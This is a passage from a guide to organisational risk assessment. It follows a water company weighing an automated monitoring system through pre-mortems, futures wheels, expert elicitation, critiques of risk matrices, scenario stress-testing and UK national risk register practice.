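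| Forty sensors had been wrong for years, and operators knew which to ignore but the system did not | Engineers list and repair the faulty sensors before the trial |
| The contract rewarded the supplier for alerts sent, so operators received hundreds of useless ones | The lawyer rewrites the target to count faults caught and false alerts |
| The director who had championed the system retired, and nobody else defended its budget | A second director becomes a sponsor |
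| Operators reported problems during the trial, and the project team left them out to meet the April date | The board receives the operators' comments unedited |

The last reason is the kind that people rarely say aloud in front of the project team. It is also cheap to prevent.

### What each method misses

A futures wheel would probably not produce the reasons about the trial, the retiring director or the suppressed comments. Its participants treat the change as settled, so they have no reason to ask whether the company prepared for it properly or would abandon it. The pre-mortem covers the months before the change and the decisions that could end it.

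The pre-mortem would miss harm that comes from success. On the company's wheel, the loss of the night repair crews followed from earlier leak detection, but nobody explaining why the project failed would begin with the leaks it found. The gradual loss of operators' skills is also easy to miss, because most operators could still run the works by hand after three years. A pre-mortem also does not identify benefits, such as the saving that could pay for another day engineer.

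Both methods covered the sensors. The futures wheel showed how a misread sensor could lead to homes losing pressure, and the pre-mortem traced that failure back to forty faulty sensors that the company could start repairing now.

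## From workshop notes to a risk register

After the workshop, the water company's risk manager has several hundred notes. These include up to 320 entries from the four futures wheels, the pre-mortem reasons, the gamestorming sheets and the risks that people wrote in silence. The risk manager has to turn them into a register short enough for the board to use, without losing the unusual risks that the company held the workshop to find.

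### Merging the notes

The risk manager should number every note and record which group it came from, so anyone can trace a register entry back to the original wording. An operator and an engineer should help with the sorting, because someone working alone tends to merge notes they do not understand with ones they do.

As in the grouping before the dot vote, notes that describe the same event belong together, even if their causes differ. "The supplier's server crashes and nobody can take over" and "a storm cuts the data link and the operator can't run the pumps" both leave an operator who has to run the works by hand but can't, so they become one entry with two causes. A note about the supplier raising its price stays separate because it describes a different event, and the company would respond to it differently.

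The merged entry should keep the most specific wording. For example, "nobody on nights has run a pump by hand since last year" is better than "staff lack skills" because it shows the company what to check.

The risk manager records on each entry how many times the note was repeated, but checks a note that appears only once in the same way as one that appears ten times. Before discarding a note that appears only once, the risk manager should ask somebody who does the relevant job what it could mean.

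### Writing a risk statement

The UK Government's guidance on project delivery describes a risk by its cause, the uncertain event and the consequence. A cause is an event or situation that is a source of risk but not a risk in itself. The water company can write its risk statement in this form, giving the consequence for one of its objectives.

| Original note | Cause | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
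| "Nobody will remember how to do it by hand" | One operator works at night and has no time to practise | The supplier's system fails and the operator cannot take over | Homes lose water |
| "They'll have all our records" | The supplier holds the only copy of the fault records | The company wants to change supplier and cannot take the records with it | The company pays more at renewal |
| "We'd catch leaks sooner" | The system notices small drops in pressure | Crews repair leaks before the mains burst | The company spends less on emergency repairs |

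The last row is a risk with a good effect, and it belongs in the register because somebody has to make sure the company gets the benefit.

Separating the cause, event and consequence helps people think of responses. For the first row, the company could address the cause by paying for a second operator during drills, the event by requiring the supplier to keep a standby server, or the consequence by arranging water tankers in advance.

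Some notes will be dropped during this rewriting. "People rely too much on technology" doesn't describe an event, and its author may not be able to supply one. The risk manager should then ask whether the company could do anything about the worry and whether anyone could notice it developing, and drop the entry only if both answers are no. The company cannot prevent a competitor from buying the supplier, but the contracts lawyer can watch for news of a sale, so that entry stays. The discarded notes go into a dated file, in case later events make one easier to act on.

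### Collecting estimates in two rounds

Suppose 60 entries remain. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* describes a way to shorten such a list. Participants submitted issues, scored them privately and anonymously, discussed them and then scored them again, and the organisers combined the second scores mathematically. The water company could do the same and take the top ten entries forward, plus any that would be disastrous, however unlikely they seem. The scores from the futures wheels can inform this choice, but they are not probabilities.

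For the shortlisted risks the company needs actual estimates. The horizon scan followed the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each person studies the question and privately writes down an estimate, with reasons.
2. The facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names, and the group discusses why they differ.
3. Each person privately makes a second estimate.
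4. The facilitator combines the second estimates with a formula, such as the average.

Participants don't have to agree. They use the discussion to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, so a senior manager can change the result only by persuading others.

When the question is about a quantity, such as the number of homes affected, each person gives a lowest plausible figure, a highest plausible figure and a best estimate, then says how confident they are that the true figure lies between the lowest and highest. The facilitator rescales the ranges to the same level of confidence. If an engineer's best estimate is 3,000 homes, with a range of 1,000 to 9,000 and 60% confidence, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end of the range by 80/60 to get an 80% range of about 300 to 11,000.

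Ranges are harder to interpret when the question is about the probability of a single event. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, acknowledge the criticism that upper and lower bounds on such a probability have no clear definition. Supporters argue that thinking about the bounds improves the best estimate, though Hanea and her colleagues say this needs more research. The water company could ask for bounds to prompt thinking, then combine only the best estimates.

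Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They asked 76 people to estimate 14 future conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, including water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish, that could later be checked against measurements. They divided the participants at random into eight groups, which worked entirely by email after an introductory conference call. Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate in the second round, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth about 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second.

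There was no comparison group that revised its estimates without discussion, so the improvement may have come partly from having a second try. But the discussion clearly corrected some mistakes. Two questions turned out to be ambiguous, and one participant who had estimated 60 starfish per survey tow realised the figure should have been 0.6.

### How many estimators are enough

Averaging works because people's errors often fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the right answer is 20% and two people say 10% and 30%, their average is right. If both are too high, the average is no further off than they typically are. Many people don't expect averaging to reduce error. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), a draft of a paper published in 2014, described five forecasters whose typical errors ranged from 10 to 50. Of 96 people, 67 thought that averaging the five forecasts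 would give an error of 30, the same as the average forecaster's.

The gain from each extra person shrinks quickly. Mannes and his co-authors analysed about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and 28,000 forecasts by economists. The average estimate of three to six well-chosen people consistently beat that of the person with the best record, and was at least as accurate as the average of everyone's estimates. In the reef study, the combined estimate of all 58 people who finished was no better than that of a typical group of five to nine.

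Choosing the right estimators is difficult. Mannes and colleagues ranked people by past accuracy, but few companies keep records of it, and it can mislead. The economist who was the most accurate of about 50 in the second half of 2005 ranked 34th and 32nd on two forecasts for the next six months. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own expertise predicted accuracy. The water company should therefore choose estimators who know different parts of the problem rather than look for the best one. About a quarter of the reef participants dropped out between rounds, so the company should invite eight people to be fairly sure of keeping six.

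Averaging experts' best guesses calls for care. In 40 panels with 698 experts, Cooke (2025, *Wisdom or Madness*) found that larger panels did not have smaller errors when he averaged their best guesses. A few guesses were wrong by enormous factors, and adding experts brought in more of them. He reports that combining the experts' full ranges of uncertainty worked much better. In a related set of 49 panels, this reduced the average error from about 1,470 times the true value to 3.8 times.

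The conflict with the other studies is smaller than it looks. Cooke's experts estimated quantities for which an answer could be wrong by a factor of a million. A probability cannot go above 100%, which limits how far one person can shift an average. Estimates of the number of homes without water can go much higher, so the company should treat the two kinds of estimate differently.

### Six estimates of one risk

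The question for the first entry is: "If the company buys the system, what is the chance that, within ten years, at least 1,000 homes lose water for more than four hours because the system failed and the operator could not take over?" The details are there to prevent misunderstandings. Six people answer a week after the workshop, so that the effect of imagining a disaster in the pre-mortem has time to fade.

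| Estimator | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Water-quality engineer | 5% | 12% |
| Contracts lawyer | 8% | 15% |
| Finance manager | 10% | 20% |
| IT security officer | 10% | 20% |
| Maintenance engineer | 12% | 25% |
| Night-shift operator | 60% | 40% |
| **Mean** | **17.5%** | **22%** |
| **Median** | **10%** | **20%** |

Without the operator's estimate, the mean of the first estimates would be 9%, so one person has nearly doubled it. The median, the midpoint of the sorted estimates, would be 10% whether the operator had written 12% or 99%. A compromise is to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives 13% here. Overcoming Bias' *Wanted*, an early report on a US forecasting tournament, recommends this method.

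No formula can determine whether the outlier is a mistake. If the operator had meant to write 6%, the mean would be 8.5% and the median 9%. But the operator explains that it took two people to run the works by hand when the screens last failed, and the plan leaves only one. The others didn't know this and raise their estimates. The operator learns that the supplier has a standby server and lowers their own estimate to 40%. What people learned raises the median from 10% to 20%. If the company had simply used the first-round median, it would have missed the most useful fact in the exercise.

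The register should show the 22% together with the range of 12% to 40%. Most of the more elaborate formulas that Hanea and her co-authors tested did better than a plain mean or median, but the methods mostly performed alike. Weighting people by their past accuracy requires many test questions when the estimates are probabilities. For ten risks, the mean is good enough.

Suppose the same people estimate how many homes would lose water, and answer 1,000, 2,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 60,000. The mean is 12,000, which is far from every estimate, and the median is 2,500, which ignores the possibility of a disaster. It is better to ask how likely the failure is to affect at least 1,000 homes, at least 5,000 and at least 20,000. The company can average the answers to each question, and no single person can move an average by more than a sixth of the scale. This is a simple way of combining people's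 uncertainties, as Cooke recommends. However, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, averaged probabilities tend to be too cautious when people disagree widely.

### The risk matrix and its critics

Most organisations would now put the risk on a matrix, also called a heat map. The rows are bands of likelihood, the columns are bands of impact, and the colour of each cell gives the priority. Five-by-five matrices are common, but the main objection to these matrices is easier to see on a two-by-two grid.

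| | Fewer than 5,000 homes | 5,000 homes or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of 50% or more** | Medium | High |
| **Chance below 50%** | Low | Medium |

Suppose no failure could affect more than 10,000 homes. A pump fault has a 35% chance of cutting off 4,000 homes, and an intrusion into the supplier's network has a 5% chance of cutting off 7,000. The matrix rates the pump fault low and the intrusion medium, even though the pump fault's expected loss (the chance multiplied by the number of homes) is 1,400 homes, four times the intrusion's 350.

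The example is based on *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), which showed that matrices do worst when severe risks are rare and common ones are mild. In both risks above, the chance and the share of the 10,000 homes add up to 75%. Along that line, every "medium" risk has an expected loss of 1,250 homes or less, and every "low" risk has 1,250 or more. So whenever the matrix ranks two of these risks differently, it is wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time. Cox called such matrices "worse than useless". He also argued that a typical matrix can correctly compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of risks, that its categories cannot guide spending, and that two people can give the same risk opposite ratings.

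In practice, the most severe hazards are often the rarest, because organisations have already worked to make them so. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a risk matrix on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit in Canada. The more severe infections were indeed rarer. The matrix ranked the real infections sensibly, and put risks in the wrong order only after the researchers added invented cases that fitted the same pattern. However, its "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000.

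A matrix can also misrank hazards that have several possible severities. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, give an example from weather forecasting. Suppose a forecaster issues a warning when any severity category reaches a 10% chance. A storm with a 9% chance each of being moderate, severe and extreme gets no warning, although it has a 27% chance of being at least moderate. A storm with an 11% chance of being moderate and no chance of being worse gets a yellow warning. Taggart and Wilke fix this by defining the categories as "moderate or worse" and "severe or worse", and rating the hazard in every one. The water company's questions about "at least" 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 homes follow the same principle.

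Many companies also multiply the row and column numbers to get a score. A weekly nuisance rated 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact scores 5, the same as a rare contamination of the supply rated 1 and 5. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which concerns safety checks in particle therapy for cancer, argues that such ratings only rank risks. The step from 1 to 2 may be much smaller than the step from 4 to 5, so it is not valid to multiply the ratings or average them across people. The company should instead average percentages and numbers of homes, and convert the result into a band only at the end.

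### In defence of the matrix

Cox's reversal depends on treating expected loss as the true size of a risk. A board may reasonably care more about one large failure than several small ones. The water company's board has set a limit of 5,000 homes for any single fault, which the intrusion could exceed and the pump fault could not. This board can therefore reasonably use a matrix with a boundary at 5,000 homes that ranks the intrusion first. That justifies the boundary, but not grouping risks that can differ a thousandfold in one cell.

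Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, lists more practical benefits. A matrix prompts discussion, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating, and it keeps people in a workshop on track. Vatanpour and colleagues also advise against abandoning matrices altogether, but want people to use them to inform decisions rather than make them. They describe a remedy from drinking-water safety plans in Alberta, Canada, where assessors score likelihood and consequence numerically and multiply the scores to place each risk in the matrix. This probably prevents reversals if the scores are realistic.

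*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further and argues for assessments based entirely on measured quantities and probability distributions. IEC summarises several quantitative techniques. An S-curve shows the probability that a loss will exceed each possible size. Monte Carlo simulation draws random values for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to build up a distribution. A bow tie diagram, by contrast, needs no numbers. It puts the event in the middle, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, and shows the controls that act on each.

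The water company does not need simulation for ten risks. Its three "at least" questions give three points on an S-curve, and a bow tie diagram suits statements written as cause, event and consequence. The company can still show the board a one-page matrix, as long as it keeps the numbers in the register.

### Owners, responses and early warning signs

According to IEC, a register also generally records what the organisation already does to control each risk, and may list further actions. The water company's first entry could look like this.

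| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The supplier's system fails, the operator on duty cannot take over, and at least 1,000 homes lose water for more than four hours |
| Causes | One operator on nights; no time for manual drills; server crash or lost data link |
| Current controls | Supplier's standby server |
| Likelihood over ten years | 22% (individual estimates from 12% to 40%) |
| Owner | Head of control-room operations |
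| Response | Two operators on nights until every operator has passed a manual drill, then a drill each quarter |
| Early warning sign | Any operator goes more than three months without running the works by hand |
| Next review | Before the contract is signed, then after the first summer |
| Decision affected | Whether to cut the night shift |

The owner should be one named person with the authority to carry out the response. If the register lists "Operations and IT", each department can assume that the other is dealing with the risk. Here the head of operations is a suitable owner, because they control the rota and can schedule the drills.

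An early warning sign has to change before the event happens. A supply interruption comes too late to be a sign, because homes have already lost water. A good sign is something that a particular person can already measure, with a set level at which the risk's owner must act. The number of months since each operator's last drill meets this test and takes a few minutes to check. For risks that the company does not control, the sign may come from outside. Late software updates or the departure of senior engineers could show that the supplier is in trouble months before it withdraws the product.

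### Testing the options against scenarios

The register describes what could go wrong with one plan, so the board cannot use it to judge whether a different plan would do better. Policy stress-testing, another method in the Government Office for Science toolkit, compares options by testing how each would work in several different futures. The session takes up to two hours. The facilitator spends 20 minutes introducing the scenarios and 10 explaining the options. Groups then have an hour to judge whether each option is robust, redundant or in need of modification in their scenario, and everyone discusses the results for the last half hour.

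The groups must accept the scenario as written, because people defending a favourite option will be tempted to change the future to suit it. The office suggests one group per scenario, but its limit of 16 people allows only two groups of eight, so each of the water company's groups would take two of the four scenarios.

The company can use the scenarios that combine the supplier's fortunes with the regulator's attitude to automated monitoring. The judgements might be as follows.

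| Option | Supplier prospers, regulator welcomes | Supplier prospers, regulator restricts | Product dropped, regulator welcomes | Product dropped, regulator restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the system and cut the night shift | Robust | Needs modification | Needs modification | Redundant |
| Buy the system and keep two operators | Robust | Robust | Needs modification | Redundant |
| Keep the present control room | Needs modification | Robust | Needs modification | Robust |

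No option works in every scenario, which is a common and useful result. The office suggests taking forward options that work in every scenario and revising those that work in none. Options that work only in some can become contingency plans or be modified. Buying the system and keeping two operators fails only when the supplier drops the product. A contract that gave the company a year's notice and a copy of its records would make it easier to switch to another supplier's system, so the company could negotiate for both before it signs.

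The table contains no likelihoods, and counting the "robust" cells would wrongly treat the four futures as equally probable. A register entry for the supplier's withdrawal has a probability, an owner and a warning sign, but does not show how the rival options would cope. The two can be combined by entering a change that the stress test suggests, such as a change to the notice period, in the register as a response. The office calls a single session rough and ready, and says complex policies may need several.

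### How the results get lost

EY, a consultancy that sells advice on risk, says that risk work at utilities tends to stall after weeks or months of surveys and assessment. Nobody is accountable for the plans to reduce the risks, and the companies lack objective indicators that would show when a risk is growing. EY also reports that 60% of boards are dissatisfied with how their organisations manage new and emerging risks, up from 55% in 2022.

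Entries without an owner are the easiest to spot, because the field is blank or names a department. A missing review date causes problems later, as the estimates go out of date. The water company's estimates assume a standby server and a certain rota, and both could change within a year while the register still shows 22%. Reviews tied to events, such as the end of the trial or the first summer, work better than annual ones because the company will have new evidence by then. The estimators can then revisit their old figures and reasons and say what has changed.

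Even a register with owners and dates can make no difference if it reaches the board after the decision. *The Orange Book Management of Risk* tells public bodies to make risk management an integral part of planning and decision-making. The water company's board paper on the purchase should therefore include the top entries and state what each would require the board to do differently. For example, the paper might propose buying the system on condition that two operators stay on nights for the first year and that the contract includes the notice period. If an entry would change nothing in the paper, the risk manager should ask why it is among the top ten.

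The Government Office for Science warns that the effects of futures work are hard to prove afterwards, because the effect is often that an organisation avoided a bad idea. The company can at least keep a trail by recording in the register which notes led to each entry, and in the minutes which entry led to each condition. If a director proposes in three years' time to drop the second operator, they can then find out why the company kept one.

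## How governments and companies have used these methods

Organisations rarely publish a record as complete as the water company's. They usually describe who attended their futures workshops and what the participants did, but seldom identify a decision that changed as a result.

### Two older American examples

One older example is the futures wheel on software costs that David Snyder drew while advising the US National Security Agency. Glenn reprints the diagram but does not record who worked on it with Snyder or what the agency did next. Snyder told Glenn that he draws a wheel with the group whenever he gets stuck in a planning exercise, and that "everything starts flowing again". That is reasonable evidence that the method gets people talking, but not that it affected the agency's software budget.

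Glenn also describes a corporate planning sequence from the Diebold Corporation in New York. In it, a company scans its surroundings, identifies the major forces, assesses their impacts with a futures wheel, develops strategies and monitors events. His source is a March 1980 Diebold forum paper whose title refers to New York Telephone's experience of bringing social and political developments into management. He does not explain how much of the sequence the telephone company used, who took part or what changed as a result.

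The futures wheel comes in the middle of this sequence, after steps that help the group choose which change to put at the centre instead of guessing. The group then needs the later steps to turn the diagram into a strategy. The water company's process follows much the same order.

### Cases from the British government

The Government Office for Science's *Futures tools and methods* (2024, last updated August 2025) is a collection of case studies on the tools in the office's toolkit. Each one sets out the problem, the approach and the impact.

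The Health and Safety Executive's *Future of energy* (2024) describes how Britain's workplace safety regulator used futures wheels. In 2016–17 its foresight team had to write a report on energy but had no energy experts. The team invited six in-house specialists to a half-day workshop. The specialists had no time to read beforehand, so the team prepared cards, each with a topic from a committee paper or another horizon scanning source.

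The six specialists first placed the cards on a poster with three time horizons, deciding by gut feeling and consensus. The team then took the cards for the middle horizon, four to seven years ahead, and put each at the centre of its own wheel. The specialists worked in pairs, then commented on one another's wheels. The team used the results to write a short article about each trend.

The workshop took only three working days of expert time, and pairs were a good choice because two people lose few ideas, if any, when they talk. Choosing one horizon made sense for a report with a fixed time frame, but it would be dangerous in a risk assessment. The group would never draw a futures wheel for anything it placed further in the future, which could easily include the water company's loss of manual skills.

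The regulator's management board received the report well, and its staff now use the same combination of methods in introductory workshops. But the Health and Safety Executive does not name any decision that the report changed.

The Environment Agency's *Future of environmental monitoring* (2024) comes closer to describing a decision. The agency had written "statements of intent" about how it would monitor the environment, such as collecting real-time data from networked sensors. It wanted to know which of them would still hold if technology developed differently than it expected. In two hours, 21 people from the agency, the environment department (Defra) and other government bodies tested the statements against four existing scenarios about wireless networks. In one, the technology stalled, and in another, only wealthy places had good connections.

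Four groups of about five people each tested two statements against two scenarios. They listed what would help or block each statement and what might force a change, then marked it as robust, redundant or in need of modification. Each group had a facilitator and a scribe. The session had 21 people, more than the toolkit's limit of 16 for this exercise, but the full group did not have to reach agreement.

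The agency then sorted the statements into those to implement and those to modify, so the workshop affected its plans. It has not published which statements changed or how well they have worked since. Four groups making four judgements each could test four statements against four scenarios only once. If that was the arrangement, no two groups judged the same combination, and a rating of "redundant" could reflect the pessimism of one group of five people. The water company could ask two groups to judge its favourite option in the same scenario and explain any difference.

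Other cases in British government differ in how far they got:

- The Food Standards Agency used a Delphi panel to gather expert views on how the food system might change over ten years. According to the Government Office for Science's *Futures Toolkit* (2025), the results helped shape the agency's research priorities.
- A project on how society might change by 2050 produced four scenarios for reaching net zero emissions. The Government Office for Science combined them with models of the energy system and tested them in workshops with members of the public. The Government Office for Science's *Net zero societies* adds that the scenarios are helping officials to stress-test policy options.
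- Directors of adult social services in the West Midlands built four scenarios in one half-day workshop, with help from the NHS's Strategy Unit. In another, they explored what each scenario would mean for care, together with people who had lived experience. The directors' chair, Richard Harling, said the work had challenged their thinking.
- Defra hired the design firm Andthen in 2024–25 to help it build a horizon scanning capability, as the Government Office for Science's *Weak signals and trend analysis* (2025) describes. The team made "future artefacts", objects from an imagined future, to bring emerging trends to life, writes Emma Mutch of Defra (Mutch (2025), in *How merging creative design and futures at Defra led to collaborative strategic*).

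The Food Standards Agency's case is the clearest of the four because research priorities determine how money is spent. A director's remark that a workshop challenged people's thinking is easier to obtain, and it could be true even if everyone went back to their previous plans.

### Futures wheels at the European Commission and the UN

The European Commission's *Futures Wheel workshop* is a ready-made session of one to three hours with a deck of more than 80 "signal cards", each describing a possible sign of change that an EU horizon scanning programme has found. Participants pick one card for a quick session, or two or three to explore a more complicated future in which several changes happen together. The Commission advises them to choose cards that make them curious. After building the wheel, they look for themes across it, or for risks, research questions or policy actions if those suit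 the purpose better.

This is a format rather than a record of a session, so it provides no evidence about results. Choosing by curiosity suits general exploration, whereas the water company already knows which change it needs to examine. Its groups could still use the cards after finishing their futures wheels. A facilitator would draw one at random and ask which entries would become more serious if that change also happened.

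The UN Development Programme (UNDP) published a slightly edited futures wheel from one of its "Strategy Check-In" sessions. Its strategy and futures team built the wheel around a possible development that was far from certain but would have a large effect. In UNDP's process, a team ranks possible developments before it draws any wheels. Afterwards it groups similar second- and third-order consequences to define the problems that its development work should address. UNDP treats a consequence that appears in several wheels as a possible sign of a deeper problem. It does not report what the team did with this wheel.

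### How the UK rates its national risks

Workshops play a smaller part in the UK's national risk assessment. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The register contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

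The guide describes the current ratings. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* and the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* explain more of the process as it worked for earlier editions:

1. Officials consult experts inside and outside government to identify risks.
2. The department that owns a risk writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of it once highly unlikely extremes are left out.
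3. The department estimates the chance of that scenario from past events, modelling and expert judgement. For deliberate attacks, analysts weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the country's vulnerability.
4. It scores the harm on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. The most severe consequences determine the overall score from 1 to 5.
5. Panels from industry, local bodies, charities and universities challenge the results.

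Analysts therefore draft the ratings and experts criticise them, rather than groups producing them in a workshop. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) uses a similar method for 22 health risks. The agency's analysts first consulted experts individually or in small teams, then held reviews in which experts compared the risks. This order protects independent opinions, as silent writing does in a workshop.

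Under an older edition of the national rules, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has published, an event generally needed only a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year to be included. Attacks qualified if there was credible evidence that somebody had the intent and the means, and that the country was vulnerable. The rules left out opportunities, although ISO's definition of risk includes good effects.

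Both assessments use the same five bands of likelihood. The health agency also publishes its bands for deaths.

| Score | Chance of the scenario | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.2% | 0 to 40 |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 41 to 200 |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 201 to 1,000 |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 1,001 to 5,000 |
| 5 | More than 25% | More than 5,000 |

Each band starts at about five times the level of the one before. This avoids one of the worst faults of ordinary matrices, because two risks in the same middle cell cannot differ a thousandfold. Anyone who wants a single number for expected deaths should therefore add the likelihood and impact scores instead of multiplying them. A 0.5% chance of 2,500 deaths, a 2.5% chance of 500 and a 12.5% chance of 100 all have an expected toll of 12.5. Their scores are 2 and 4, 3 and 3, and 4 and 2, which each add up to 6. Multiplying gives 8, 9 and 8, which ranks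 the middle risk first even though all three have the same expected toll.

The health agency averages its impact scores, whereas the national register bases its score on the most severe consequences. Averaging can hide a disaster, because an event that scored 5 for deaths and 1 on four other measures would average 1.8. The water company should follow the national register and rate each event by its worst consequence.

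### What the ratings mean for a water company

Two entries in the 2026 register are close to the water company's concerns. The first is the failure of water infrastructure and loss of drinking water. The government raised its impact to 5, or catastrophic, after further analysis found much larger effects on essential services than expected. The matrix places it in the same cell as a pandemic, with a 5% to 25% chance. The second, a new entry, is a cyberattack in which malware leaves a water company unable to see or control its systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that it has the same 5% to 25% chance but only a moderate impact.

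The government assesses accidents over five years and attacks over two, so the same 5% to 25% chance works out at about 1% to 6% a year for the accident and about 3% to 13% a year for the cyberattack. If both sit at the same point in the band, the cyberattack is more than twice as likely as the accident in any given year.

The figures also apply to the country as a whole. If 20 water companies were equally exposed to the cyberattack and the chance stayed constant, each would have a roughly 1% to 7% chance of suffering it over the ten years of the contract. The risk manager could give the estimators that range as a starting point, then ask whether sharing live readings with a supplier makes this company more exposed than the others.

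The rating also covers only one version of each event. The Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the 2019 method, and the Academy warned that a single scenario can hide the combined risk from many variations with different likelihoods and impacts. It recommended using a range of scenarios for each risk. It also recommended giving impact and preparedness more weight than likelihood, because nobody can estimate the likelihood of every risk with confidence. The government adopted many of the Academy's recommendations for its 2021–22 assessment.

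The two British assessments handle diseases that nobody has seen yet differently. The health agency did not give "Disease X" a separate entry because it did not consider its method suitable for an entirely hypothetical threat. The national register includes unknown pathogens in its pandemic entry and gives that entry a likelihood. A company assessing an AI system it has never used can likewise leave the system out or cover it in a broader entry with a likelihood.

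### Long-term risks, including AI

The Academy also recommended a separate process for chronic risks, which build up slowly over years. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them, including the effects of AI. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science produced it because they considered estimates of probability and impact less effective for problems that are continuous and spread across a whole system.

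Officials gathered evidence for this work and had other departments and academics challenge it. For the sections about the future, they used existing government scenarios and held futures workshops to generate ideas where no scenarios existed. They then mapped which chronic and sudden risks were most likely to affect each other. Their account of the method does not give the number of workshops or describe the participants.

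The results feed back into the national register. At each update, the departments responsible for its risks must show how chronic risks such as AI make sudden events more likely or more serious. A workshop idea can therefore influence a national rating, but only after analysts and reviewers have examined it.

The government also advises organisations to use the analysis in their own workshops. A mixed group picks several chronic risks, possibly at random, and writes short scenarios in which they combine. It chooses the most challenging one and uses a futures wheel to explore how the scenario might develop over 20 years. The group then lists what the organisation should do to reduce the impact, adapt to it or take advantage of it, and what it should continue or close down. Finally, the group picks its three most important actions.

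The government's own example combines AI, cybersecurity and skills shortages. In it, attackers use AI to design ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Firms try to hire more defenders, but too few people have the skills, so many firms remain exposed. The example illustrates how to use the method, and no organisation has reported using it to reach a decision.

The government has published assessments of 25 of the 26 risks, which make 2,300 possible sets of three. Choosing sets at random is worthwhile because there are too many to try, and because a group that always chose the most obvious set would mostly repeat what it already believed.

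The water company might combine the AI entry with those on skills shortages and the dominance of global technology companies. In one resulting scenario, most water companies in the country buy the same monitoring system and stop training people to work without it. A faulty update then affects all of them on the same night, so the neighbouring company that would normally lend engineers and tankers has no help to spare. The water company's futures wheels began with its own purchase, so its groups had little reason to think about what the neighbours would buy.

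### Company cases

The Royal Academy of Engineering used interviews, expert input and desk research to prepare 17 case studies for its review, some involving companies. The most useful for a risk manager is an assessment by the consultancy KPMG for an insurer that wanted to know whether one large cyberattack, hitting many customers at once, could cost it more than its financial reserves.

KPMG started with seven general routes of attack and used them to develop severe but plausible disasters, looking for points where losses would accumulate. It then modelled predictable threats mathematically, using past events and the strength of existing controls. It used brainstorming for plausible threats that had never happened. For severe threats that nobody could predict, it examined the impact and the response. The insurer used the results to decide how to spread its risk through reinsurance, which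 is insurance for insurers.

The water company could divide its own risks in the same way. It has enough records to model burst mains. It has no records of misread sensors at an AI supplier, so that risk suits a workshop. To prepare for a total failure with an unforeseen cause, it needs to know how many tankers it can send out.

Shell tests its strategy against a bank of scenarios, some of which look as far ahead as 2100. It develops them with a wide range of experts and starts from the decisions each set has to inform. After Covid-19 began, it added shorter-term scenarios about how the crisis might develop. National Grid's electricity system operator published four scenarios for energy supply and demand to 2050, which differed in how fast the country cut emissions and how much society changed. It built them from models, data and open consultation, and they informed decisions about investment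 in the network.

The scenarios in these examples have a known user and a known decision, which the Health and Safety Executive's report lacked. However, the Academy's short descriptions do not identify a particular investment that Shell or National Grid made differently because of a scenario. The examples also come from large organisations with specialist staff. The Academy warns that robust scenarios can need a lot of data and expert time, so a company with one risk manager is unlikely to be able to copy these organisations.

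The Academy also includes a study of natural hazards in Guatemala. Researchers combined workshops with published research, interviews, field visits and official bulletins to work out which hazards could trigger others, such as an earthquake that causes a landslide. The Academy attributes part of the benefit to the process itself, because the organisations involved began to think about how their hazards were connected. Many workshop organisers make a similar claim, which may well be true, but few test what participants know before and after.

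### Whether foresight improves results

The Government Office for Science writes that policies are more likely to succeed when officials use its toolkit. Its case studies illustrate how the toolkit could help, but they do not compare policies made with it to similar ones made without it.

Most published cases also come from people who ran the work or belong to the organisation that did. The Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive each published their own, and the Government Office for Science's *The new Futures Toolkit is here!* (2023) thanks people across government and beyond for contributing case studies. These contributors know the details best and have no obvious reason to invent participants or timings. But someone whose workshop produced nothing is unlikely to volunteer a case study, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often workshops fail. The "impact"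 sections are therefore the least reliable, especially when they report that people found a session valuable.

Outside evaluations have mostly looked at method. A review of environmental foresight published by the Office for Environmental Protection, a watchdog, recommended more backcasting and policy testing, so that studies of the future would identify actions the government should take now. This advice is sensible, but it does not show whether earlier studies led to better decisions.

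In *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) assessed how well firms' foresight practices in 2008 matched their needs, then compared the firms' results in 2015. Firms with a closer match tended to be more profitable and to have grown more in market value.

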